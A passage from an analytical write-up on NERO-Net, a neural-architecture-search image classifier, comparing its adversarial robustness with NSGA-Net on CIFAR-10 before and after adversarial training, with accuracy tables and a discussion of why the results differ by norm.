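|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 | 93.47 |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 39.73 / 38.0 | 47.88 / 44.8 |
| PGD-20, $L_\infty$ | 0.00 / 0.0 | 0.13 / 0.1 |
| One step, $L_2$ | 54.99 / 52.6 | 58.35 / 54.5 |
| PGD-20, $L_2$ | 0.28 / 0.3 | 8.69 / 8.1 |

NERO-Net fails more slowly than NSGA-Net under both norms, but it isn't robust. PGD-20 found adversarial examples within the $L_\infty$ limit for practically all the images that the network still classified correctly under FGSM. Under $L_2$, the network was less accurate than if it had given every image the same label. Valentim and colleagues write that it "would be misleading" to call the network robust under these attacks.

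Longer training raised NERO-Net's accuracy under FGSM by about 15 points, from 33.25% to 47.88%, without any change to the architecture. The two figures were measured on different images, but the increase is nearly twice NERO-Net's eight-point lead over NSGA-Net. An undefended network's accuracy under attack therefore depends heavily on its training as well as its design. During the search, small changes to a design affected accuracy under attack much less predictably than clean accuracy, which makes it harder to credit the result to any particular feature of the winning design.

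### The same two networks after adversarial training

Valentim and colleagues then trained both designs adversarially, using seven-step PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. NERO-Net has 26.72 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.37 million. The table again gives accuracy first on the images each network initially classified correctly, then on the whole test set.

| Attack | NSGA-Net (%) | NERO-Net (%) |
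|---|---|---|
| None | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| PGD-20, $L_\infty$ | 50.75 / 43.1 | 44.69 / 37.6 |
| AutoAttack, $L_\infty$ | 47.13 / 40.0 | 40.40 / 34.0 |
| PGD-20, $L_2$ | 64.45 / 54.7 | 72.83 / 61.2 |
| Two AutoAttack components, $L_2$ | 60.79 / 51.6 | 70.98 / 59.7 |

The choice of denominator matters most when comparing these networks with those in other papers. NERO-Net scores 34.0% over the whole test set, the denominator most papers use. Its 40.40% score, which covers only part of the test set, is closer to the 44.87% that Ou and colleagues reported for the weakest searched network in their comparison.

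Under $L_\infty$ attacks, NERO-Net is about six points less robust than NSGA-Net over the whole test set, despite having eight times as many parameters. This counts against a simple version of the capacity claim, in which any larger network is more robust, and against the idea that the search found a design that is easier to train robustly, at least for the norm used in the search.

Valentim and colleagues offer two explanations. A larger network may need more data and time to converge. They also used the same training settings for both designs to keep the comparison fair, and those settings may suit small networks better. In preliminary experiments with standard training, they found that changing the settings measurably affected accuracy under attack, and they expect the same for adversarial training.

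The training recipe could well be part of the reason, since large networks often need different settings from small ones. NERO-Net may have trained too little, but it may also have overfitted. The schedule cuts the learning rate after 100 of 200 epochs, and Huang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can lose several points to overfitting late in training. Comparing robust accuracy on the training and test images would help to identify the problem. If it is much higher on the training images, NERO-Net needs less training or more data, and if it is low on both, it may need longer training.

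Neither explanation accounts easily for the $L_2$ results, where NERO-Net leads by about eight points over the whole test set after the same training. A difference in its gradients might. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a small change within a limit $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1\ \text{ under } L_\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\ \text{ under } L_2 .$$

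On a CIFAR-10 image, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, $\|g\|_1$, can be up to 55 times its length, $\|g\|_2$. The ratio is largest when the gradient is spread evenly over all the pixels. A network with shorter but more evenly spread gradients would be harder to fool under $L_2$ and easier to fool under $L_\infty$. Valentim and colleagues don't report the gradients, so this remains to be tested.

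They argue that the $L_2$ lead and the better results after standard training make up for the weaker $L_\infty$ results. NERO-Net may be a better choice than NSGA-Net for someone who expects $L_2$ attacks. But the comparison doesn't show that NERO-Net's wiring is responsible for its advantages, because the two networks differ so much in size. A fairer comparison would use a version of NSGA-Net widened to 27 million parameters.

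The search started from NSGA-Net and selected undefended networks for resistance to attack. After five runs, it had produced a network that withstood FGSM better than NSGA-Net but gained less $L_\infty$ robustness from adversarial training. Valentim and colleagues leave open whether the best design after standard training is also the best after other kinds of training. Among the cells of NAS-Bench-201, the rank correlation between PGD accuracy before and after adversarial training was only 0.382. A search for designs that are easier to train robustly should therefore adversarially train at least its final candidates before choosing one.
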